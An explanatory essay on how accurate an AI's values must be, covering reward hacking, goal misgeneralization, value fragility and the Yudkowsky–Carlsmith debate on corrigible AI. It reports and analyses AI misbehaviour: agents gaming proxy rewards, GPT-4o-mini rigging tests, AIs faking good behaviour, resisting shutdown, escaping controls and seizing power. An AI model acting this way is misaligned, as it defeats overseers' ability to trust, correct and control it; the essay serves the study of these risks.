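# How much of human values an AI must get right given the situations it actually enters

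## What it means for an AI's values to be accurate enough

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of it concerns how an AI comes to value some outcomes over others, and how closely its ranking must match the one people would give. Suppose a household robot is trained to score the condition of a house. It scores clean floors, washed dishes and unbroken furniture much as the family would, but it gives its highest score to a house with nobody in it, because an empty house stays clean. The robot can clean and move objects, but it has no way to make the family move out.

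Two owners who agree about the robot's values might still disagree about whether the mistake matters, because they disagree about which situations count. A practical owner might say it doesn't matter, since the robot will clean well for years and its odd preference will never have any effect. A more cautious owner might point out that somebody could later connect the robot to the thermostat, the door locks and the family's email.

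### States, rewards and regret

The technical terms come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical scores for what it does. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. For a cleaning robot, it might include where the dirt is, where the people are and how much charge the battery has. A *policy* is the AI's rule for choosing an action in each state. Each action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance.

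The *true reward* is the score that people's actual values would give a state or an action. Nobody can write this function down, and people's values may not be consistent enough to define one, but researchers assume it exists so that they can do the mathematics. In practice, designers optimize a *proxy*, which is any stand-in for the true reward. One common proxy is a *learned reward*, an estimate fitted to data such as people's choices between pairs of answers. *Regret* is the true reward of the best available policy minus the true reward of the policy chosen. If the best cleaning routine open to the robot scores 10 by the family's values and the robot chooses one that scores 7, the regret is 3. Regret counts only the policies available to the robot, so a robot that cannot paint incurs none by leaving the walls shabby.

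States can also be grouped by whether the AI can bring them about and whether it does. *Conceivable* states are all those anyone could describe, including the emptied house. *Reachable* states are those that some policy available to the AI could bring about, given its abilities and surroundings. *Visited* states are those that its actual policy brings about, weighted by how often. The robot could pour bleach on the parquet, so a bleached floor is reachable, but if it only ever vacuums, it never visits that state.

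The link between visited states and a policy's score is exact. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it as

J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) · R(s, a)

where J is the long-run score of policy π under reward R, the sum runs over every state s and action a, and μ_π(s, a) is the share of its time that the policy spends taking action a in state s, with later moments counting for less. A state that the policy never enters has a share of zero, so an error about it drops out of the sum. Scoring one policy correctly therefore takes accuracy only on the states it visits. Choosing the best policy takes more, because a full comparison needs a score for every candidate, and between them the candidates visit every reachable state. Even then, nothing in the formula calls for accuracy about states that no available policy can produce.

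An AI has *global accuracy* if it is right about value in every conceivable state, and *local accuracy* if it is right within a limited set of states. Claims of local accuracy should specify the set, because accuracy on the states the AI visits is a much weaker requirement than accuracy on all the states it could reach.

### Why nobody can list the situations in advance

The situations a robot enters depend on its values, so designers can't list the situations first and then check its values only on that list. Suppose the robot can leave the parquet dusty, vacuum it or soak it in bleach, and the family would score these results 3, 8 and 1. The learned reward scores them −5, 8 and 9. It is wrong by eight points about both the dust and the bleach, so any test that averaged the errors would treat the two alike. The error about dust has no effect, because the robot would not leave the floor dusty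 even with the correct scores, but the error about bleach makes it bleach the floor every day, at a regret of 7.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show how sparse data can produce the same result. In their example, a system uses old records to choose whichever of three options has the highest estimated average. A poor option with only a few records can get the highest estimate by luck, even if a good option has many records. The problem gets worse over many steps. Guarantees for a system that trusts its estimates this way require data on the states that the best policy visits, which is reasonable, but also on the states that the learned policy visits, which nobody knows until learning is over. The usual solution is to require data on every policy the system might have learned, which again comes close to requiring accuracy over all reachable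 states.

Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a few self-driving cars that help regulate a stream of human drivers. The goal was to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the researchers optimized for average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic ran freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under a policy that imitates human driving to about −57,380. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so checking the proxy against ordinary traffic would have revealed little wrong with it.

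Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, in which a proxy tracks the true reward under some reference policy, but a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Small changes in actions can be enough to shift which states a policy visits. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step still led to patients' glucose moving far outside the healthy range.

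Overvaluing and undervaluing answers have similarly unequal effects when training language models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model that answers a single prompt while training gradually changes the probability of each answer. In its simplest version, the push on an answer equals its current probability multiplied by the gap between its score and the average score. An answer that scores below average becomes less likely, and an error that leaves it below average usually does no harm. A bad answer with an inflated score can become more likely if the model already gives it occasionally, but an answer that the model almost never gives receives almost no push. The paper also proves that scoring a mediocre answer too low can speed up learning, since training can otherwise stall on that answer when it starts out more common than the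 best one.

Undervaluing an answer still hurts if that answer was the best one available. The guarantee about rare answers also weakens over time, because the initial probability below which an error is provably negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

### Reward, values and behaviour

The bleaching robot acts directly on a score, but most trained systems act on dispositions they acquired in training, when a reward was used to adjust their internal workings. The reward used in training, the values the system ends up with, and its behaviour can therefore each be accurate or inaccurate.

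*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin, which was what its designers wanted. During training, collecting the coin was closely correlated with heading for the end of the level, and the agent learned to do the latter. Its reward was right and its behaviour in training looked right, but its values were wrong, as became clear once the coin and the end of the level were separated. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is named after this kind of failure, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal that served well enough in training.

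Conversely, an incomplete reward may produce good values. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) compares the training signal to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. On this account, a reward has to be right only about what happens during training, because a score for something the system never does cannot shape it. A reward could then be badly wrong about emptied houses and still help to produce a robot that cares about the family. The account of the mechanism is persuasive, but it does not show that anyone knows how to instill the intended values reliably. Correct scores on everything that happens in training are not enough to do so.

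Training an AI only on answers that deserve perfect marks can still worsen its dispositions. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) describes an experiment on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers gave it programming problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the wrong one. The model did so 28% of the time. The researchers then discarded every rigged solution, kept 146 honest ones, removed the instruction and trained the model on what remained. On new problems of the same type, the model rigged its solutions significantly more often than it had before the training. The final answers in the training set were all honest, but the reasoning before them often focused on the tests, and in 32% of cases it included a stated intention to pass them. The result comes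 from one coding task and a multiple-choice variant, and two other models that already cheated at high rates cheated less after training on the same data.

An AI affects people directly through its behaviour. The values it acquired in training matter because they produce that behaviour in situations nobody tested. The training reward no longer shapes these values once the AI is deployed, and they have to be accurate enough for deployment, which may include much that training did not.

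### When the right order is enough

The standard for accuracy can also be stricter or looser within a single set of states. A robot that picks one result from a list needs to identify the best one, but not how far apart the scores are. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) applies this to language models that generate several answers and use a learned reward to select one. The learned reward has to rank the answers in the same order as the true reward, but its scores can otherwise differ.

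When results are uncertain, a robot's choice depends on how much it values each result, as well as on how it ranks them. Suppose a clean kitchen is worth 2, a spotless house 3 and a failed attempt 0, and the robot must choose between a certain clean kitchen and an even chance of a spotless house or failure. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average, so the robot should clean the kitchen. If the spotless house were worth 100 instead, the ranking would be the same, but the gamble would be worth 50 and the robot would take it.

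The AI's values must therefore rank policies in the right order, which leaves much less room for error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites an earlier theorem that two reward functions rank all policies alike only if they differ by some combination of three changes. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second adds bonuses that cancel along the way, so that their total depends only on where the AI starts. The third moves reward around among the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. An AI that only has to find the best policy can tolerate more error, since mistakes in ranking two bad policies don't matter as long as both stay below the best one.

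### Fragility as sensitivity

People in the field usually discuss how much is lost through a small error in values under the heading of *value fragility*, the claim that strong optimization for slightly wrong values yields outcomes of little or no value. Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, doubted in a 2019 post that small errors would lose so much value. In a review of that post, Turner objected that people were arguing over whether value is fragile as if the question had one answer. Fragility measures how much the worth of the final outcome, by human standards, changes when the motives of those who shape it change, so it depends on the starting point and on how events are assumed to unfold from there.

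How accurate an AI's values must be therefore depends on which part of the system changes and what happens next. Changing the goal of a finished machine that maximizes a formula is different from changing the training of a system that is still learning what people value. The damage from the same flawed values also depends on whether the AI searches relentlessly for the highest score or settles for something ordinary, and on whether society notices harm early and responds. Someone who expects a single AI to take control quickly will call value fragile, while someone who expects many weaker systems under steady supervision will not, even if they agree about how far the AI's values are from human ones.

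One reply to Turner proposed leaving the future course of events out of the definition and asking instead which kinds of error lose a lot of value. Its toy model starts from the best possible state of the world and considers small moves away from it. The loss is roughly ½ Σ λᵢdᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance moved in direction i and λᵢ is how sharply value falls off in that direction. A move of two units loses 0.02 if λ is 0.01, and 20 if λ is 10. If an AI's limits confine it to changes that people hardly care about, even sizeable errors lose little value. The model has a long list of problems, as its author conceded. An obvious one is that it holds only near the best state, whereas a strong optimizer with mistaken values may end up far from it. But the model does bring reachable states back into consideration, because they determine the directions in which the AI can move.

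### The three views

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a future shaped by anything that hasn't inherited human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. This comes close to requiring that a very powerful AI's values be accurate across the immense range of states it could bring about. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts much of this for an AI that optimizes the long-term future extremely hard, but argues that people should instead build an AI that follows instructions safely. Such an AI must behave well on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, meaning those that give it a real option to act against human control, but its motives can be strange in other respects. Grace thinks imperfect values can be good enough if people keep correcting AI systems as those systems spread.

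These views differ partly over how much of the world future systems will be able to reach and how hard they will search it for high scores. Carlsmith's position also depends on whether dispositions that looked safe in training will hold up on the first dangerous input unlike anything in training. Grace's depends on whether people can find and repair a bad set of values before the AI that has them can stop the repair.

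## The view that small errors in values lose almost everything

Yudkowsky starts from the idea that human value has many separate parts. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a future missing just one essential part could lose all its worth, even if it kept everything else. He thinks more than one part is essential in this way, but not every part.

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind that wanted almost everything people want, but didn't share their dislike of repetition, would find the best experience it could produce and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy without caring what those feelings are about. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A third might value everything people do except conscious experience. It would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them.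 Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't quite know whether this last case is possible.

Yudkowsky argues that endless repetition is pointless only by human standards, so a machine would not reject it just because it was very intelligent. An agent that maximizes a score has reason to explore as long as it might find something better, and after that it does best by repeating the best option it has found. He regards people's desire for novelty for its own sake as a quirk of how evolution built them, so other minds need not share it.

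Yudkowsky also addresses readers who would happily leave the future to alien minds. He says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with goals he could never understand. But such a galaxy will exist only if something works to bring it about. The wish for many kinds of mind is itself a human value, and it is missing from a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

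The essay mostly states a conclusion, and Yudkowsky says that the full defence takes up about three quarters of his earlier posts on the same blog. Its examples make it plausible that certain omissions would be terrible, which is a weaker claim than that most small errors would be. In *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same month, he says that a future without any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would lose most of its expected value. He adds that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few qualities. That suggests a mind could differ from humans in many other ways and still produce something worthwhile.

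### Why more options make every choice extreme

Yudkowsky returned to the argument with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of the readers' questions on the book's website is *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* They answer that the odd cases are evidence that AI systems are pursuing something other than what their makers intended. Such cases are rare today, they argue, but a superintelligent AI would have so many new options, including some it invented itself, that practically every choice it made would be extreme by the standard of its training.

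They compare this to the human diet. Our distant ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to much the same foods as a taste for nourishing food would have, and no food available to them could have revealed the difference. The invention of ice cream revealed it by changing which states people could reach, even though their tastes stayed the same.

The ice cream analogy is good evidence that values which used to favor the same choices can favor different ones when new options appear. It is weaker evidence that nearly everything of value would then be lost, since most people who like ice cream still get the food they need. To conclude that the future would be worthless, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to assume that an AI would search its options much harder than people do when they choose dessert.

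They quote Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on the effect of hard search. He observes that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

Suppose a household robot has 100 units of electricity to divide between cleaning and heating, and its objective includes only cleaning. It will put all 100 units into cleaning, because every unit taken from heating allows more cleaning. If the heating ran on a separate supply, the robot would have no reason to change it. Russell's remark therefore applies most strongly to things that need the same resources as the AI's goals, and an AI with ambitious enough goals could use almost any resource.

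How much the family loses depends on how cleaning and heating combine in its own values:

| The family's true value | Best possible result | Result when the robot ignores heating | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| c + h | 100 | 100 | none |
| √c + √h | about 14.1 | 10 | about 29% |
| c × h | 2,500 | 0 | all of it |

Omitting heating destroys all the value only in the last row, where no amount of cleaning can make up for a freezing house. Yudkowsky's examples need values that nothing else can make up for. Consciousness fits well, because it is hard to see what could compensate for having nobody around to experience anything. Boredom is more doubtful, since someone could reasonably think a universe of identical happy moments is worth a good deal.

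Yudkowsky and Soares add that extreme solutions are certain when the objective is linear and the options form a convex region with straight edges, because a best option then always lies at a corner. If the robot valued heating at 0.99 per unit and cleaning at 1, it would still leave the house unheated. But if it maximized the nonlinear objective √c + 0.9√h, it would give heating about 45 units, and a family that valued √c + √h would lose only about 0.1% of the best result. Yudkowsky and Soares say that many real problems resemble the linear case closely enough for something similar to happen. That may be true, but it is a judgement about what an AI's values will look like and doesn't follow from the theorem.

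### Why partly right values might not give a partly good future

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the common expectation that an AI with mostly good values would produce a mostly good future. They say that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice. It might have one drive somewhat like curiosity and another somewhat like conservationism, and observers might find both encouraging. With enough power, it might pursue its curiosity without any consciousness and preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself. People who care about conservation might edit nature too, for example by removing the mosquitoes that kill children.

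In the most hopeful version of the objection, the AI cares mostly about other things, but one of its billion preferences is for free people to get what they want. It might then spend a billionth of the universe on that preference, which would be plenty for everyone alive. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up preferences in this way. Even if it did, they think its other preferences would distort this one, and "free people get what they want" could be interpreted in many ways. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

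They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and the list doesn't show how likely any of them is. It does show that giving a low weight to the right thing differs from giving some weight to a distorted version of it. A low weight on the right thing can be enough once the AI's other wants are satisfied, whereas a distorted version can stay harmful however many resources the AI devotes to it.

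Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to end up with every human value except one, the near miss described in the 2009 essay. They write that engineers who could get that close would almost surely be able to stop the AI from charging ahead before the work was finished. They are more worried about an AI whose values produce humane behaviour in training but favour something quite different once it can reshape the world. Yudkowsky has explained elsewhere why training might not catch this. Failed predictions expose a false belief, but nothing in the world similarly corrects values that fit the tested cases and go wrong on a wider range.

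*Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another of the online answers, grants that a careful designer who understood the problem could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error. The designer wouldn't have to list every human desire, because they could try to make the AI want to do what people mean. But Yudkowsky and Soares think current training methods are much too crude for this.

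### The argument as a set of premises

The argument combines claims about an AI's values, how hard it optimizes, and which states it can reach.

1. Human value has some essential parts, and a future that lacks even one of them is worth almost nothing. (Values)
2. Training will leave an AI with values that match human ones in familiar situations but get at least one essential part wrong. (Values)
3. A much more capable AI will be able to bring about states very unlike those in its training. (Reachable states)
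4. Across this larger set of states, the ones that score highest by the AI's values will no longer be good by human values. (Values and reachable states)
5. The AI will search hard enough to find the highest-scoring state and bring it about. (Optimization)
6. People will be unable to stop or correct it. (Reachable states, because human resistance limits what an AI can bring about)

These premises require the AI to rank a good state first among those it can reach, but not to value every possible state accurately. Yudkowsky and Soares say that flourishing people have to be part of the AI's "most preferred reachable outcome". A superintelligence could reach too many states for anyone to check them all.

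The usual argument that high scores stop going with good outcomes is called extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimize for it. Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in *An even deeper atheism*. Two sets of values may agree fairly well over a small range of options, but a powerful optimizer searches a far larger range, where the agreement breaks down. The fact that a state has the highest possible score by the AI's values is then no evidence of its worth to humans, so the best guess is that it is worth as much as a random arrangement of matter and energy, which is roughly nothing.

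Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, and that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the agreement fails. The reconstruction assumes that the agreement disappears completely at the extremes. If some of it survived there, the AI's favourite state would tend to be better than a random one, possibly much better.

### Whether people would ruin the future for one another

Carlsmith mainly worries that the argument seems to apply to people as well. Some of his friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that had no connection to reality. Yudkowsky describes both futures as worthless. If the friends still held these views after careful reflection, they would be paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's point of view.

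Agreement on ordinary moral questions doesn't remove the difficulty. Carlsmith cites the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track before heading in very different directions. Nearly all moral systems approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. But taken to extremes, utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even two utilitarians can disagree, because one who wants to maximize happiness seeks a universe full of bliss, while one who only wants to minimize suffering might prefer an empty one. Carlsmith extends this logic until a person can't trust even their own future self, whose values might change slightly after reading a book.

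He doesn't accept that conclusion. He expects that a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips if they gained control of it. If he is right, at least some differences in values don't ruin the outcome under strong optimization, and proponents of the argument have to explain why the differences between humans and AI systems would.

The natural reply is that AI systems differ from people far more than people differ from each other. Humans have similar bodies, genes, brain structures and ways of growing up. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that early humans learned to predict one another by using their own brains as a template, which may be why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. AI systems did not acquire their abilities this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who imagine an AI caring about them a little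 unconsciously assume it also has the many other values that humans share.

This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the claim from a warning about small errors to a prediction that the errors in AI systems will be large. Carlsmith points out that nobody has measured how much similarity is enough. An AI trained on an enormous amount of human writing may also be closer to people in some respects than the comparison of bodies and brains suggests.

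Whether small errors lose almost everything also depends on what counts as small. Carlsmith repeats Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular ways of being "slightly different". Dropping consciousness from a long list of values changes the list only slightly, but it enormously changes how those values rank possible futures. Suppose instead that an AI's score for every reachable state were within one point of the true reward. It could overrate its own choice by a point and underrate the best state by a point, so the state it chose would be at most two points worse than the best one, however hard it searched. Value fragility can therefore be true of errors that are small only in the number of values they affect, or only in familiar situations, but not of errors that stay small in every reachable state.

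Yudkowsky has sometimes made the broader claim. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if an exact definition of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, the value an AI created would fall rapidly as the definition began to mutate. Changing one byte could alter the meaning a great deal or hardly at all, so the claim needs more support than the examples of missing boredom and missing consciousness provide.

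People may also disagree about what "almost nothing" means. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how good the future is likely to be, concludes that a single flaw could leave the future far short of the best that humanity could achieve, even if the world were abundant and had avoided the obvious catastrophes. But it allows that many of these futures would be wonderful in absolute terms. A future that lost most of the possible value could still contain billions of happy lives, unlike a universe of paperclips.

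### Whether language models have already solved part of the problem

Early warnings about AI often featured wishes that went wrong. In a story by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

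Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, pointed out that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released that year, usually did what people meant, unlike the genie or the broom, and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers had expected it to be hard both to write down a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would and, separately, to get an AI to care about that function. He took GPT-4 as evidence that writing the function was easier than they had thought, because developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to a model and use its answer as the rating. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

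Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right values into its preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this harder. A MIRI document that Barnett quotes points out that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't suddenly abhor contraception. Another critic observed that a very short program could dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody would think this solved alignment. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes it.

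Much of the disagreement disappears if we distinguish the learned reward from the values a system ends up with. Barnett's evidence suggests that developers can get a much better learned reward than the early stories implied, but it doesn't show that an AI trained on that reward will come to value what it rewards. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) goes further than Barnett and argues that much, if not all, of the earlier thinking about AI risk assumed that people couldn't convey their values to a computer. Yudkowsky's reply gives good reason to doubt that his own argument depended on that assumption.

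Still, the distinction between knowing values and having them may be less sharp in language models than the critics suggest. One participant in the discussion asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences without sharing them. Another, sympathetic to MIRI's account of the history, thought current models did care about people's preferences and the open question was whether this would last under much stronger optimization. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand honesty without being moved by it, but thinks an early grasp of such concepts makes them more likely to shape its motives. Natural selection could not aim human desires directly at genetic fitness, which weakens the comparison with ice cream.

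Even a model that rates outcomes as well as a thoughtful person might not be a safe target for a powerful optimizer. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, especially since the early stories were about capturing what an ordinary person wants. The point about the stories is fair, but people normally judge outcomes that other people have thought of. A powerful optimizer would search for whatever the model rated highest, including outcomes so strange that no human judgement exists to compare with the rating.

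## The view that values need to hold only in the situations an AI meets

Joe Carlsmith grants that value is fragile in an AI that pursues long-term outcomes without limit, but he doesn't think anyone should build one. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, published in November 2025 shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, he also grants that current training methods would probably get such an AI's values wrong. The methods are therefore unfit for building a *sovereign*, Yudkowsky's word for an AI with values so good that people could let it run the whole future and give up the power to correct it.

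Yudkowsky's alternative to a sovereign is a *corrigible* AI, which doesn't want exactly what people want but doesn't take over either. People often use the word more narrowly, for an AI that lets them shut it down or change its values. On Carlsmith's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better goal for now but expect that attempts to build it will fail. Carlsmith thinks their main argument doesn't show this, because it concerns which long-term outcome an AI would like best. Even a perfect sovereign would take over, since power helps with almost any long-term goal. Accurate values about outcomes therefore don't keep an AI under human control, and Carlsmith argues that an AI can be kept under control without them.

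He asks instead for an AI that follows instructions and rejects harmful options on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, those that give it a real chance of escaping human control. Its values can be wrong in situations that never arise, and even on a dangerous input, as long as the result is odd or useless behaviour and not a bid for power. This standard is still stricter than accuracy about visited states alone, because in each dangerous situation the AI has to be right about the actions it rejects as well as the one it takes.

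### Judging actions and ranking outcomes

Carlsmith's case depends on a difference between values that rank outcomes and values that judge actions. Suppose someone knows that refusing to lie today will lead them to tell five lies next week. A person who wanted as few lies as possible would lie today, while a person who simply refuses to lie would not, because they consider only whether this action is a lie.

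Carlsmith wants an AI to check at each step whether an action follows its instructions, and not to take the action if it doesn't. Unlike an AI that considers only its present action, one that tried to follow instructions as much as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist being shut down, because it can't follow instructions while it is off.

People will also want AIs to pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years. Carlsmith answers that an AI could do this because its instructions call for it, much as a virtuous person might work tirelessly to save children because virtue demands it. Different copies of the AI would receive different instructions, and none would have a permanent goal of its own for the future.

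Yudkowsky has long argued that a capable agent will end up acting as though it maximized a single consistent score. Otherwise, somebody could lead it through a series of trades that each looked attractive but together left it where it started, only poorer. Carlsmith replies that the theorems behind this argument don't include time. A person who refuses to lie can have one consistent set of preferences at three o'clock, about not lying then, and a different consistent set at four. Being exploitable may also do little harm. Charm and energy seem to contribute more to people's success than immunity to such trades.

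This reply answers the abstract argument but leaves a practical problem. An AI that has to make money without breaking the law will sometimes find that the law rules out a profitable action, and the better it is at making money, the more ways around the law it will notice. Carlsmith thinks this is the real problem with relying on rules.

### Filters and targets

Image classifiers, which are trained to label what a picture contains, don't recognize objects the way people do. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus while people still see a gorilla. But classifiers usually do well on ordinary photographs that weren't in their training data. Carlsmith compares choosing a picture of a cat from a set of pictures to choosing, from a set of possible actions, one that fits a common-sense reading of the instructions. If training can produce a system that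 does the first reliably on new pictures, he sees no obvious reason why it couldn't produce one that does the second reliably in new situations.

Producing the most cat-like image possible is much harder than recognizing cats. A classifier's concept of a cat only has to put most real pictures on the correct side of a line, but a search for the highest score will exploit any quirk in the concept. Carlsmith mentioned in a December 2025 talk that ChatGPT, when asked for a maximally cat-like picture, just draws a cat. He thinks a better test would search directly for the image that a network scores highest, since asking the network may not produce that image, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them. A commenter on Grace's 2019 post had suggested the same test and quoted research in which images optimized to make a network's neurons fire came out full of noise and nonsensical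 patterns. Networks that respond most strongly to such images can still be good at recognizing things, which supports the distinction between recognizing cats and producing the most cat-like image.

Carlsmith applies this to an AI that is safe partly because it refuses to be dishonest, even when lying would gain it power. A second AI has "schmonesty" instead, a similar concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some other cases. The second AI isn't necessarily unsafe, because the two concepts may also agree in every new case that matters. Human concepts of honesty differ too. If Bob and Sally agree about everyday honesty but disagree about some bizarre hypothetical cases, someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation needn't expect Bob to lie in it.

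An honest person also doesn't spend the day looking for the most honest thing to do. They rule out dishonest actions and then choose among the rest for other reasons, so honesty works as a filter and not as a target. Suppose a family tells its household robot to get the best price for an old car, and the robot rules out any plan that scores below 5 for honesty:

| Plan | Price | Honesty | Schmonesty |
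|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise the car with its full service record | 3,000 | 9 | 8 |
| Clean the car, then advertise it | 3,400 | 8 | 6 |
| Wind back the mileage | 5,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Send buyers every photograph ever taken of the car | 2,500 | 6 | 10 |

The two scores differ for every plan, but with either one as a filter, the robot rejects the mileage fraud and cleans the car. With the score as a target, it includes the service record if it is maximizing honesty and sends the photographs if it is maximizing schmonesty. That mistake is only a nuisance. Carlsmith makes the same point about AIs in general, arguing that an AI that tried to take the most schmonest action might behave strangely, but that nothing about schmonesty would give it a reason to take over the world.

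The filter looks less secure if the robot searches for more plans. Suppose it thinks of keeping quiet about the failing brakes unless a buyer asks, which would bring in 4,800. The plan scores 2 for honesty but 6 for schmonesty, so it passes the faulty filter and brings in more than any other plan that passes. Maximizing the price leads the robot to a plan whose schmonesty score is too high, even though the robot isn't trying to maximize schmonesty.

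A questioner at the December talk raised a similar worry, that a very capable AI might get much of its ability from searching through possible actions, whereas image classifiers apply what they have learned without searching. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to fear how AIs will generalize, and said he hoped that refusing certain actions would expose a concept to less pressure from search.

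In a note to his essay, Carlsmith concedes that small errors are a problem when a concept has to restrain another strong drive, as with the car. He thinks a broader motive such as following instructions may be safer. If the robot wants a good price only because the family asked for one, damage to its motive for obeying may also weaken its interest in the price. The robot would then be less useful, which people can tolerate more easily than a robot that deceives buyers. The broader motive would not help if the damage removed only the limits on how to get a good price and left the robot's interest in the price intact.

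### The missing premise

Carlsmith points out that value fragility, which concerns outcomes, doesn't show that instruction-following AIs are doomed. To show that, Yudkowsky and Soares would need a separate claim, which he calls the fragility of corrigibility. According to this claim, even if one set of criteria leads an advanced AI to behave safely when it meets new options in the real world, a slightly different set that produces exactly the same behaviour in training and testing would probably lead to a catastrophic bid for power.

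He doesn't think anyone has made a good case for this. Showing that an AI has strange motives establishes that it will do something strange in some possible situation, but not that the situation will ever arise, or that the AI will seize power rather than talk nonsense or give up. He thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mostly argues that AIs won't generalize perfectly, and too rarely addresses how well they need to.

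Any such case would also have to fit how existing systems behave. Language models act reasonably well in many situations that their training didn't cover. Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat episodes such as the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the scarcity of similar episodes as evidence that it is easier. One reader of his essay replied that good behaviour is weak evidence about very capable AIs. The reader argued that an AI that cared only about its reward would work well while it couldn't escape its controls, and that it wouldn't be surprising if it stopped working well once it could escape.

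The reader's example shows why good behaviour on safe inputs can't settle the question. But it assumes an AI with one particular motive, and doesn't show that slight errors in an AI's motives usually produce that motive. Still, the lack of a good argument that safe behaviour is fragile isn't evidence that it is robust. Carlsmith presents his own view as a guess, and says that an AI that might destroy the world must be far more reliable than an image classifier.

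### Four steps from safe inputs to dangerous ones

Carlsmith had set out what it would take to meet this standard in an earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). Carlsmith describes it as a way of dividing up the problem and doubts that it deserves to be called a plan. It has four steps:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, where it has no real chance of escaping human control, and check accurately that it does so.
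2. Make sure that the AI isn't faking its good behaviour to mislead people about what it would do on dangerous inputs.
3. Study how behaviour carries over from some safe inputs to others, until people have good reason to be confident that it will carry over to the dangerous inputs the AI will meet.
4. Give the AI instructions that rule out seizing power on those inputs.

He thinks the last step may be fairly easy, because sabotage and escape plainly violate almost any reasonable instructions. The first three are hard because nobody can safely run the most important test, which is whether an AI would turn down a chance to take over the world. People would have to give the AI that chance, and if it accepted, they couldn't correct the mistake and try again.

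People sometimes get things right without such a test. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him, though the friend has never had a good opportunity, and engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt. But researchers understand far less about how an AI thinks than friends understand about each other, and even on safe inputs they may be unable to tell whether its complicated work is honest.

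Researchers could offer the AI a fake opportunity and watch what it does, but the AI might realize it is fake. Some situations are much easier to check than to fake. For example, to convince an AI that somebody had found the factors of a huge number used in cryptography, researchers would need the real factors, because the AI could check them by multiplying. Carlsmith thinks it may become possible to change an AI's beliefs by intervening directly on its internal workings, but he doesn't think anyone should rely on fake opportunities.

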